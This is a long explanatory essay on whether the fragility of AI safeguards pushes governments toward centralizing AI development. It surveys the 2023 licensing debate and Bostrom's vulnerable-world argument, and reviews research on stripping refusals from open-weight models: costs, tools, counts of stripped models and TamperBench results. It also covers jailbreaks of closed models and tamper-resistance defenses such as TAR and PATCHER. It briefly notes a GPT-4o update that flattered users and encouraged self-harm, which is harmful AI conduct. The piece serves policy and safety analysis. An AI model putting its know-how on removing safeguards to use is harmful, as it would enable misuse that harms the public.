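# Do fragile AI safeguards force the centralization of AI development?

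## The argument in six steps

AI safeguards are measures meant to stop people from using an AI model for harm. Developers train some into the model and run others around it. Many are fragile, meaning a person with modest skill can get past them or remove them. Some critics of AI regulation argue that if a government takes this fragility seriously, it will go from one control to the next until only one or a few developers are left.

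### Weights, refusals and release

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets their values. In pre-training, which is long and expensive, the model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. The developer then trains it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples. This teaches it, among other things, to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon.

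Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. A developer can use it to make a model refuse harmful requests, but anyone else with the weights can fine-tune the model again on examples in which it complies. According to the experiments surveyed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), such refusals are shallow and easy to reverse. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity so that its safeguards stop working. A stripped model is an open-weight model that has lost its refusals but kept its abilities.

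Whether a stranger can tamper with a model depends on how the developer releases it. A closed model stays on its operator's servers, and users reach it only through a service. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, lists seven levels of access, including intermediate levels such as closed models that customers may fine-tune through the operator's service. "Open-weight" is not quite the same as "open source", since most developers who publish weights don't release the training code and data.

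The operator of a closed model can add safeguards outside the weights, such as filtering requests and answers, watching for patterns of abuse and closing accounts. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave the filters out. Closed models are still far from secure. Users find jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse, without changing its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition that produced over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 deployed AI systems. But an operator who learns of a jailbreak can change the system for every user at once.

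The developer of an open-weight model has no such power and cannot take the model back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites can remove it, which deters many casual users. But anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep them or post them elsewhere, and each holder decides whether to install a fix. If testers discover a dangerous ability a month after release, copies of the model with that ability will stay in circulation.

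Developers still have good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can study a model closely, people with little money can adapt it to a neglected language or a specialist trade, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Open weights also spread power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if kept closed. It also puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, so an ability protected by an operator's filters today may be in a public file within a year. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the think tank CFG, already counts thousands of versions stripped of their safeguards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

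### The steps

The argument from these facts to centralization runs as follows.

1. Anyone can cheaply remove the refusals from any open-weight model.
2. No training method will change that.
3. A stripped model lets many people do grave harm that they could not do otherwise.
4. So governments must restrict the release of weights.
5. Release restrictions leak, so governments must go on to control chips, training and users.
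6. Only one or a few developers can operate under such controls.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about engineering. Step 2 would fail if someone developed tamper-resistant training, which makes safeguards survive later tampering. Step 3 is about marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools. A model stripped of its safeguards might answer every dangerous question and still add little risk if a library or last year's model would have been just as useful.

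Step 4 moves from factual claims to claims about what governments must do. A release restriction is any rule that stops or conditions the publication of weights, including a duty to test before release as well as a ban. Step 5 assumes that weights get out anyway, through theft, release in another country, or a second developer training an equivalent model. A government that still wants to prevent the harm then turns to compute controls, which are rules on the chips, data centers or training runs that AI requires. Scholars of slippery slopes have long asked whether a rule that only partly works leads to a stricter one. Step 6 is an economic claim, and concentration also has other causes.

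This six-step argument is a reconstruction. Nobody appears to have published it in exactly this form, and most of its material comes from a dispute in the summer of 2023.

### The licensing dispute of 2023

That July, researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes published *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a plan for regulating the most capable models. It proposed safety standards, duties to report to regulators and possibly a license to deploy such models or even to develop them. The plan was partly a response to what the paper called the proliferation problem. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, but running it afterward cost far less, so many more people could misuse one than could create one. The paper cited LLaMA, a language model whose weights Meta gave only to researchers who applied. Users had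 posted the weights on several public websites within a week.

Their proposals were more measured than their critics sometimes acknowledge. Anderljung and colleagues called open release a potentially important public good. They thought it might be prudent to withhold dangerous capabilities until developers could show that deployment was safe. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk AI, where other approaches looked inadequate.

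The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) attacked the plan in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an essay that began as a critical review of it. He starts by comparing models of this type to computers and pens. All are general-purpose devices, and no maker can guarantee that such a device will never be used for harm. One of his reasons is that anybody could fine-tune an open model, so it could not carry the same guarantee as an approved closed model, even if both came from exactly the same training.

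If the law requires a guarantee anyway, the developer can comply only by denying everyone else direct access to the model. The public gets a narrow service instead. For example, ChatGPT's users at the time could have tightly controlled conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 but had no access to the model itself.

A power gap then opens between people inside the company, who can study the weights, alter them and use the model to build its successor, and people outside, who can only send it messages. Howard concedes that this would be merely a shame if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. His argument assumes instead that AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, so that everyone who competes for money or power needs full access. Large companies and most governments could train their own models, at a cost he put at around $100 million. Others would turn to theft, bribery or blackmail,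 and stolen weights cost nothing to copy.

Howard also did not expect limits on computing power to hold. Gamers own the same kind of chips that train models, and volunteers could pool their machines over the internet, as they had done for scientific projects such as Folding@home. Yo Shavit, who co-wrote the licensing plan, had examined how governments might monitor AI chips. Shavit observed that exhaustive enforcement would mean policing individuals' personal computers, which he judged ethically unacceptable. Howard replied that centralized control would require such policing. He wrote that "the only way" to ensure the compliance the plan called for was to surveil all the world's computers and bomb data centers, which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested as a last resort.

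He concludes that governments should regulate what people do with models and leave development alone, hold those who cause harm liable, and require disclosure when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a pathogen, securing every such printer would be a big job, but smaller and less invasive than restricting every computer. Meanwhile, many experts with full access to strong models would be looking for threats.

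The essay describes two endings, and the six steps lead only to the second. In the first, the controls leak, and powerful models reach large companies, governments, organized crime and anyone who finds a copy on the dark web. That world is unequal, but no one has a monopoly. In the second, surveillance makes the controls hold, and only a few developers remain. The argument also depends heavily on the word "ensure", because preventing every misuse might well require control of every computer, while preventing most misuse might not. Anderljung and colleagues write of ensuring compliance in one place and of reducing the likelihood and severity of risks in another.

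One of the plan's lead authors later answered the essay, pointing out that the plan had already acknowledged each of the main objections. In its closing list of possible bad effects, the plan says that licensing "could have the effect of centralizing power" with the licensed companies, and it also lists abuse of government power and capture of the regulator by industry. As remedies, it suggests powers against abuse of market dominance and public support for wide access to low-risk systems. The lead author granted that the paper should have discussed centralization at greater length and agreed that openness is the right default, but disagreed with Howard about exceptions. At a joint seminar, the plan's authors had asked Howard whether he would still favor open release of a system that turned out to resemble an atomic bomb more than the right to vote. By the lead author's account, he replied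 that AI is not like an atomic bomb, which leaves open what policy should be if he is wrong.

The reply is convincing about licensing, where the plan states the danger explicitly. It does less to answer the complaint about full access and narrow service, which the plan's list hardly covers. Both sides also said little about a sentence that bears directly on step 5. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that if training became cheap enough for millions of actors, more effort might have to go into regulating the use of models and protecting against dangerous uses. The proponents of licensing therefore considered responding to a leak by moving toward their critic's policy and away from surveillance.

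### The same steps with the opposite conclusion

Four years before this dispute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) but reached the opposite conclusion. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most are white or gray, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom is writing about technology in general, and AI is one of several candidates for a black ball.

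Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist who discovers this wants to keep it secret, but to persuade colleagues to stop publishing he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. The government might close the physics departments, but the dismissed students would try to guess the reason, and some would guess right. Employees would let the secret slip, spies would carry it abroad, and scientists elsewhere would rediscover it. Trying to confiscate all the glass would be hardly more effective.

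He hypothesizes that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop every individual who plans something terrible, the world cannot reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

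Milder measures fail against a true black ball because of those few people. Deterrence does not work on them, and restricting access to materials, which he considers a great way to handle some lesser threats, is useless once the ingredients are everywhere. That leaves policing that can stop nearly every attempt in advance, together with strong global governance. He sketches a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device that streams video and sound to automated monitors, and calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Under the hypothesis, a single dominant superpower could supply the global governance.

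Bostrom does not recommend building any of this. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and grants that such a system could protect despots from rebellion. He claims only a pro tanto reason for stronger control, one that counts in favor without settling the matter, and its weight depends on how probable the hypothesis is. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a response written before Bostrom's paper appeared in a journal, Robin Hanson doubted that technology is moving toward easy mass destruction and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

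The two camps agree on a lot. Howard and Bostrom both think that some technologies cannot be designed to be safe in everyone's hands, that people will get around limits on access, and that only something close to total surveillance would stop a determined individual. They also describe the same compromise. Bostrom's 2019 paper proposes that DNA synthesis machines no longer be sold to anyone who wants one, and that a few closely monitored providers offer synthesis as a service instead. This is the narrow window described in Howard's 2023 essay, but Bostrom recommends it as a precaution.

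Howard and Bostrom disagree about how to respond to the conditional "if we insist on safety, we must accept surveillance". Howard finds the surveillance intolerable, so he stops insisting on safety. Bostrom thinks the surveillance may be justified if the alternative is ruin. This disagreement stems from another about step 3. Howard expects wide access to help defenders more than attackers, whereas Bostrom's paper is about technologies for which it would not. The strength of step 5 therefore depends on step 3. A government can tolerate almost no leaks if a single one means a ruined city, but it can tolerate many if each means another competent fraudster, as governments do with most crimes.

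### What "logically push" can mean

People who say that fragile safeguards logically push governments toward centralization may have any of three claims in mind.

On the necessity reading, centralization is the only option if steps 1 to 3 are true. This is what Howard means by "only way". One workable alternative is enough to refute this claim.

On the weaker, likelihood reading, fragile safeguards make centralization more probable through political pressure, commercial interest or the habits of regulators. Anderljung and colleagues make a claim of this sort when they admit that licensing could centralize power, and so does the essay when it calls licensing a potent centralizing force. The relevant evidence is what governments have done when safeguards failed, and a single counterexample does not refute the claim.

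The prudence reading is that a sensible government ought to choose centralization, given the stakes. Bostrom's pro tanto reason is a cautious version of this. Facts alone are not enough to judge this claim, because somebody has to weigh the danger of misuse against the danger of concentrated power. A government might have excellent reason to centralize and never do it, or do it for bad reasons.

"Centralization" is just as vague. It can mean control of frontier AI by a few firms, by one firm, or by a state that directs the firms. With a few firms, customers can still switch and rivals can still expose each other's failures, but a single firm faces no such check. A state can have control even when there are a dozen developers, if they all need the same office's permission and follow its orders. The main concern in the 2023 essay is a handful of companies, though it adds that a licensing board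 might become the most powerful group in the world. The 2019 paper is about the power of states. Step 6 as it stands covers only the number of developers, so a government could centralize AI by taking charge of a crowded industry without making step 6 true.

### The arithmetic of a chain

An argument that depends on several plausible steps is less plausible than any one of them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each step has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% a step, it would be about 53%. If five steps had a 95% chance, a single step at 30% would still reduce the overall chance to about 23%.

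The probability of each step is conditional on the earlier steps holding. A government that has already restricted release has shown that it is willing to act, so step 5 is probably more likely after step 4 than it would seem on its own. Estimating each step separately and multiplying the results could therefore make the overall probability too low.

AI development might also centralize for reasons unrelated to safeguards, above all the cost of training, so 26% is not the overall chance of centralization either. The argument depends on the difference between the chance of centralization with fragile safeguards and the chance with robust ones.

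If, again using invented figures, other causes would produce centralization 40% of the time, and governments would never start down the six steps with robust safeguards, then the chance of centralization with robust safeguards is 40%. Assuming fragile safeguards means assuming steps 1 and 2, which leaves four steps at 80% each, or about a 41% chance that all four hold. In the remaining 59% of cases, other causes still produce centralization 40% of the time, which adds about 24 points. The total is 65%, which is 25 points higher than with robust safeguards. In general, if *c* is the chance that steps 3 to 6 hold once safeguards are fragile, and *b* is the chance of centralization from other causes, fragility raises the chance of centralization by *c* × (1 − *b*).

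If *b* rises to 70%, the total rises to 82% and the difference shrinks to 12 points. The forecast is then more alarming, but fragile safeguards account for half as much of it.

Fragile safeguards can even make centralization less likely. Open models that nobody can lock down give many people access to capable AI, so fragility might weaken the other causes of concentration. If it lowered *b* from 40% to 25%, and *c* were only 10%, the chance of centralization would be about 33% with fragile safeguards and 40% with robust ones. Evidence that a few companies dominate AI therefore proves little by itself. The argument needs evidence that governments tighten their control because safeguards fail, and that this concentrates AI more than open weights spread it.

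## Step 1: how easily refusals are removed

Step 1 is the claim that anyone can cheaply remove the refusals from any open-weight model. Experiments leave little doubt that removal is cheap. Nearly anyone can get a model without refusals, though mostly because people without the skill to remove them can download a model whose refusals somebody else has removed. It is less certain that removal works on every model, because nearly all the published tests used models far smaller than the largest ones now available.

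### Why refusals are shallow

A model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers find it hard to remove this knowledge afterwards. Safety training mostly changes how the model responds to requests, so a model that declines to explain how a poison works usually still contains the explanation.

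Research on the internals of models supports this, and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews much of it. One team found that a common form of safety training left a model's ability to produce toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass it. Another estimated that about 3% of a model's weights are critical to safety. In 13 chat models, refusal depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity, and suppressing that pattern stopped the refusals while leaving most other behavior intact. Researchers still disagree about whether a single pattern fully explains refusal. But someone who wants the knowledge that a model withholds needs to change only a small part of the model to get it.

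The two main ways to remove refusals are fine-tuning and abliteration, which edits the weights directly without further training.

Two papers from 2023 made the problem widely known. Qi and colleagues broke the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and at most a few dollars. They also found that fine-tuning a model for innocent purposes can accidentally weaken its refusals. Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to get a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 to refuse only about 1% of harmful requests.

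### TamperBench

Later researchers used different models, attacks and scores, which made their results hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, through the same nine kinds of tampering. Seven kinds imitate an attacker who wants harmful answers, and two imitate a customer who adapts the model to harmless work. Other researchers had trained five of the models, all versions of a single Llama model, to resist tampering, but these five did little better than the rest, as the section on step 2 explains.

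The team assumed an attacker with full access to the weights and some patience. For each combination of model and type of tampering, they tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result. This is a sensible way to test whether refusals can be removed, but it overstates what a careless first attempt would achieve.

After the tampering, the researchers gave each model harmful requests, and an automatic grader scored every answer from 0 to 1. An answer scores high if it complies, gives specifics and sounds convincing. Because vague answers score lower than detailed ones, an average of 0.74 doesn't mean that the model answered 74% of the requests. The grader doesn't check whether answers are correct, so confident instructions that would fail in practice can still score well.

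In the worst case, all 21 models scored above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Those undefended models averaged nearly as high across all the malicious attacks, at 0.82 to 0.85, so an attacker would not have needed to pick the best method. Harmless fine-tuning did much less damage. The standard chat version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after the malicious kinds.

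A model's score after tampering also depends on its original score. Mistral's chat model scored 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 after, so tampering accounts for less of its final score than it would for a more cautious model that also reached 0.90.

Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its earlier score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search for the highest harmfulness score would favor models that the attack had badly damaged. When they dropped the limit, one Qwen model's test score fell from 59% to 18%, whereas the limit would have required about 53%. Such a model might agree to every request but give little help with any. The test is also a fair stand-in for other abilities, because when scores on it fell by a tenth or more, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions usually did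 too.

A model that complies with a harmful request may not be able to carry it out. In one experiment that Young cites, removing a model's refusals raised its rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, coding models with their refusals removed agreed to plant vulnerabilities in software, but model size limited how often they succeeded. Removing refusals lets a user reach what the model could already do but adds no new knowledge, so a weak model stays weak. Step 3 covers how much danger a strong model without refusals adds.

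### Are newer models harder to strip?

If developers were getting better at making refusals hard to remove, the same effort to remove them should leave more refusals in a new model than in its predecessor. Young tested this in November 2026 on five pairs of older and newer releases, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. He edited the weights directly, gave every method the same limited number of attempts, and tried 972 harmful requests on each edited model.

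The results were mixed. With the established methods, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than the older model's. With a more recent method, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Only one of these increases, for the established methods on the Olmo family, clearly exceeded the variation expected between repeated runs. In Google's Gemma family, the newer model looked more resistant, but the whole difference came from one collection of requests for malicious code, and on the public test sets the newer model looked less resistant.

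One attempt on Gemma 4 even made the model refuse more than before, so removal does not always work the first time. But these figures come from a fixed and fairly small effort with one family of techniques. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and can try again or switch to fine-tuning if the first edit fails.

### What removal costs

*Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on a proposed defense, compares the computing time needed for two ways of getting an obedient model. Removing the refusals from a finished model took between 1 and 1.83 GPU-hours (hours of work for a single graphics processor). Teaching a model fresh from pre-training, which has no refusals yet, to follow instructions takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, or about 270 to 1,400 times the higher removal figure. An attacker who wants an obedient model would therefore do better to remove the refusals from a finished one.

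In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), safety training took about ten hours on eight processors. Undoing it took about three minutes, or roughly 1/200 of the time.

Neither comparison includes pre-training, which costs far more than anything that follows. If a leading model cost $20 million to train in 2023, in line with Anderljung and colleagues' estimate, the $200 that Lermen and colleagues spent that year was a hundred-thousandth of it. This ratio is rough, because they removed refusals from a smaller model than the leading ones, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Someone with $200 can remove a published model's refusals but cannot build a capable model, and so depends on a developer to publish the weights.

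Removing refusals also takes less skill than it used to. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, reports that until late 2025 it required some programming and a working knowledge of the model's internals. A free tool then reduced the job to a single command. People published about 89 new models with refusals removed per month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before the tool's release, and about 338 per month in the four and a half months after it. The number of people or groups producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

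Most users don't need even that much skill, because one competent person can remove a model's refusals and post the result for everyone else to download. Estimates of the money and expertise required therefore show who can be the first to do this, but are a poor guide to who can use the modified model afterward.

### How many stripped models are in circulation

Published counts of models with their refusals removed range from about 3,500 to more than 11,000, mainly because researchers have counted different things. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk in late 2025, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper reported about 7,000, based on a search of Hugging Face for two common labels for such models. Anyone can repeat that search, but it misses models with other names and includes any model that uses one of the labels, whether or not its refusals have been removed.

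Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, trained software to recognize stripped models using a small set of known ones. It identified 11,598 among more than 700,000 models on the site. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The stripped models averaged 15,461 downloads, though a few very popular ones account for much of that.

The most detailed count, by 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched Hugging Face for dozens of keywords in several languages, checked everything known producers had posted, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. These included 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies that other users had made to run on ordinary computers. The rest were mostly false hits, with a few hundred blends of several models and collections of harmful training examples.

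The originals and copies together come close to the figure from Lin and colleagues, but 11,600 is not the number of different models. Even 3,471 may be too high, because the company counted pages on the site rather than distinct sets of weights. Nobody checked the sorting by hand. But the survey left out other download sites and private copies, so the true number could be higher.

Taking models down achieves little because each original has 2.4 copies on average, usually in other people's accounts. After the survey, one account with 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models remained elsewhere.

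The number of models also doesn't measure their quality. About 41% of those in the 10a Labs survey have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which makes them small enough to run on a laptop and much smaller than frontier models. Some also still refuse some unsafe requests. In an earlier study of 8,608 such models, which 10a Labs cites, the models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests (Sokhansanj, 2025).

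People also remove refusals from more capable models. OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss for additional safety testing, in which it fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks. It concluded that releasing the weights would not add substantially to the danger from existing models, and published them in August 2025. According to CFG, hundreds of versions with the refusals removed have appeared since.

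### The largest models

On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. It has 350 times as many parameters as the largest models in the main TamperBench comparison.

Hossain and colleagues ran preliminary tests on larger models. Under one kind of malicious fine-tuning, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.86, against 0.81 for the version with 8 billion. A Llama model with 70 billion scored 0.93, against 0.83 for the smaller Llama. Of the larger models, they tried a second attack only on the Qwen, and the score was almost the same as for the smaller version. Within this range of sizes, the larger models were no more resistant. Young also cites a study of 24 open models in which susceptibility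 varied with the model and its safety training rather than its size.

These results still don't prove that Kimi K3 is as vulnerable. TamperBench tested its larger models against only one or two attacks, compared with nine for the small ones, and its largest model was a fortieth of K3's size. Altering a model with trillions of parameters takes much more hardware, and an edit that works cleanly on a small model might damage a large one. Outsiders have removed refusals from Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, which is some evidence from closer to K3's scale. The best guess is that the largest models are just as vulnerable to anyone with the equipment, and no published evidence shows that size protects them.

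Kimi K3 may have had few refusals to remove, at least for hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it shortly before its weights were released. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that its intact safeguards did not stop it from trying to write code that exploits software flaws or from carrying out offensive operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Those American models are all closed, and the testers turned off the safeguards that normally surround them so that refusals would not hide what they could do. Members of the public would have to get past those safeguards to use the models for such an attack.

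Moonshot took a different approach with its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it introduced the model in October 2026, the company said it had reduced the model's ability to hack (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Removing a model's refusals does not restore an ability it lacks, although further training might.

### How closed models differ

The safeguards on closed models fail too. Over two years of testing, the AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it examined, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The announcement also reports that safeguards are improving but differ greatly between companies.

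Some operators also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which is how Qi and colleagues got past refusals in 2023. OpenAI's fine-tuning service later included a safety check. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers paid OpenAI $17.42 and $37.95 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on two sets of harmless examples. Open-weight models became more harmful after similar training, but the OpenAI models became slightly less harmful on average, and the service's log recorded a safety evaluation. The researchers could not see what else OpenAI had done, and harmless examples are an easy test. Hossain and colleagues cite other work in which attackers disguised their training examples to get past such checks.

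So a skilled attacker can often break either type of model, but the developer of a closed model can do more about it afterwards. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger version of gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI had no way to reverse that release, and it can't see how people use their copies. By contrast, someone who jailbreaks ChatGPT to get help with a cyberattack leaves a record on the company's servers and can lose their account.

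These advantages have limits. An operator can repair only the failures it notices, and it cannot take back an answer it has already given. Some operators watch their users much more closely than others, and a neglected closed model could do more damage than a weak open one. If a closed model's weights were stolen, its operator would have no more control over the stolen copy than a publisher has over an open-weight model.

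## Step 2: whether training can make safeguards survive tampering

Step 2 is the claim that no training method will make safeguards hard to remove. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods meant to do this. Most are designed to make a model's refusals hard to undo. Others leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that it has little to reveal if someone removes the refusals. Outside testers have broken nearly every refusal defense they have examined. Leaving knowledge out has worked better, although researchers have recently disputed how much protection it gives.

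### Measuring a defense by its cost to the attacker

Anyone who holds a model's weights can change any of them, so no training can make a safeguard permanent. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and conclude that a defense can at best make the work onerous. Safe makers similarly rate a safe by how many minutes it resists a burglar with good tools.

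Researchers usually measure an attacker's work in training steps. At each step, the attacker's software runs a small batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly so that the model does better on them. The more steps a defense forces an attacker to take, without making the model worse for other users, the more it succeeds. Steps are a crude measure, because one step takes far more computation on a large model than on a small one, and the attacker also needs suitable examples and some skill.

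A defense can raise an attacker's costs only up to the price of the cheapest substitute for the protected model. Attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch, or to distill one by training a new model on the protected model's answers, have no need to tamper. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) leaves out these attackers.

### Training against a simulated attack

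The best-known defense of this kind is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2025. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model and penalizes whatever harmful behavior results. Training works by lowering a number called the loss, which is high when the model does badly on its examples. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give a loss for TAR that simplifies to

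L(θ) = E[H(A(θ))] + λR(θ)

θ is the set of all the model's weights. A is a simulated attack of several training steps, so A(θ) is the weights after the attack. H is high if the attacked model favors a harmful answer over a refusal, and E is the average over a collection of simulated attacks. R measures damage to ordinary abilities. It rises if the model predicts harmless text less well, or if its internal activity on that text drifts from the original model's. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much preserving those abilities counts. If training succeeds, the model still refuses after the simulated attacks.

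Wang and colleagues designed SEAM, also from 2025, to make an attack backfire. A model that learns to comply with harmful requests should lose its other abilities in the process. The method relies on gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights would raise that loss fastest, so a training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Let *g* be the gradient for harmful answers and *b* the gradient for harmless ones. SEAM's loss includes the cosine of the angle between them:

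cos(g, b) = (g · b) / (|g| |b|)

The product g · b multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, and |g| and |b| are the lengths of the gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, and training pushes it toward −1.

An attacker who then takes a step of size η against *g* changes the harmless loss by about −η(g · b). If the cosine between *g* and *b* is −1, this equals +η|g||b|, so the harmless loss rises and the model gets worse at ordinary work as it gets better at harmful work. Two further terms in SEAM's loss move the model away from harmful answers and train it to refuse. The calculation holds only for small steps near the released weights and doesn't show where the gradients will point after hundreds of steps.

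TAR takes a lot of compute because the developer has to simulate a new attack for every step of defensive training, which in practice keeps the simulated attacks short. PATCHER, a method from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), avoids this by simulating one long attack and using the result many times.

1. The developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful answers for 300 steps.
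2. The developer subtracts the original weights from the copy's weights. The result, δ, records how far the attack moved each weight.
3. The developer returns to the original model and trains it for 1,000 steps on safe answers to harmful requests, keeping δ fixed.
4. The next round starts from the improved model, with a new simulated attack.

The defensive training lowers the loss

L(θ) = αC(θ + δ) + (1 − α)C(θ)

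where C is the loss on the safe answers. C(θ + δ) is high if adding the attack's displacement to the weights stops the model from giving safe answers. C(θ) is high if the model doesn't give them even without the attack. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. The researchers used 0.5, because at 1 the model sometimes produced incoherent text.

PATCHER's fifteen rounds include 4,500 steps of simulated attack. Simulating a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defensive steps would take 4.5 million attack steps. In total, PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long when attack and defense ran in parallel on separate processors.

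The researchers also give a mathematical argument for the shortcut. As the simulated attack gets closer in length to the real one, the possible error in the defensive training shrinks, and reusing δ adds only a smaller error. But the argument assumes that the real attacker trains on the same harmful examples as the simulated one.

### One defense against three sets of data

The main experiment shows what happens when that assumption fails. The researchers defended a model with 1.5 billion parameters and then attacked it with 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, by default on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 math problems. Each attack took its harmful examples from one of three public collections. PATCHER's simulated attacks had used other examples from the first collection, BeaverTails. The table gives the share of harmful requests from AdvBench, a common test set, that the model fully complied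 with after each attack.

| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56% | 91% | 18% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70% | 92% | 37% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76% | 97% | 71% |

When the attack data resembled the data in the simulated attacks, PATCHER cut compliance by two thirds. With Toxic-DPO as the attack data, the difference was five points, about as much as results varied between repeated runs. TAR did worse than ordinary training in every row of the table, but a team with a rival method ran the tests.

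The 18% and the 71% are both accurate, but once a model is public, the attacker chooses which data collection to use. A regulator who wants to rely on such a score needs it to come from the worst attack that a competent tester can find, using data that the developer did not prepare for. An average would be misleading. Compliance over the three collections averages about 42% for PATCHER and 68% for ordinary training, but an attacker who tried all three would reach almost the same rate against either. The results also depend on the test questions. On a different test set, compliance after the Toxic-DPO attack was only 16% with PATCHER and 25% with ordinary training.

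### What outside testers found

Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench to test five defended Llama models, all of which came from the designers of the defenses. One defense, CRL, left the average harmfulness score under malicious attack at 0.85, the same as without a defense. TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76, but even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Of the lost points, 8 came from failing to follow the required answer format and the rest from wrong answers. Few people would want such a model, so a developer has little reason to release one.

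The team then applied seven defenses to each of three models. Four left the average harmfulness score under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Two others cut the Llama models' scores on the general test to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing, and the damaged models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

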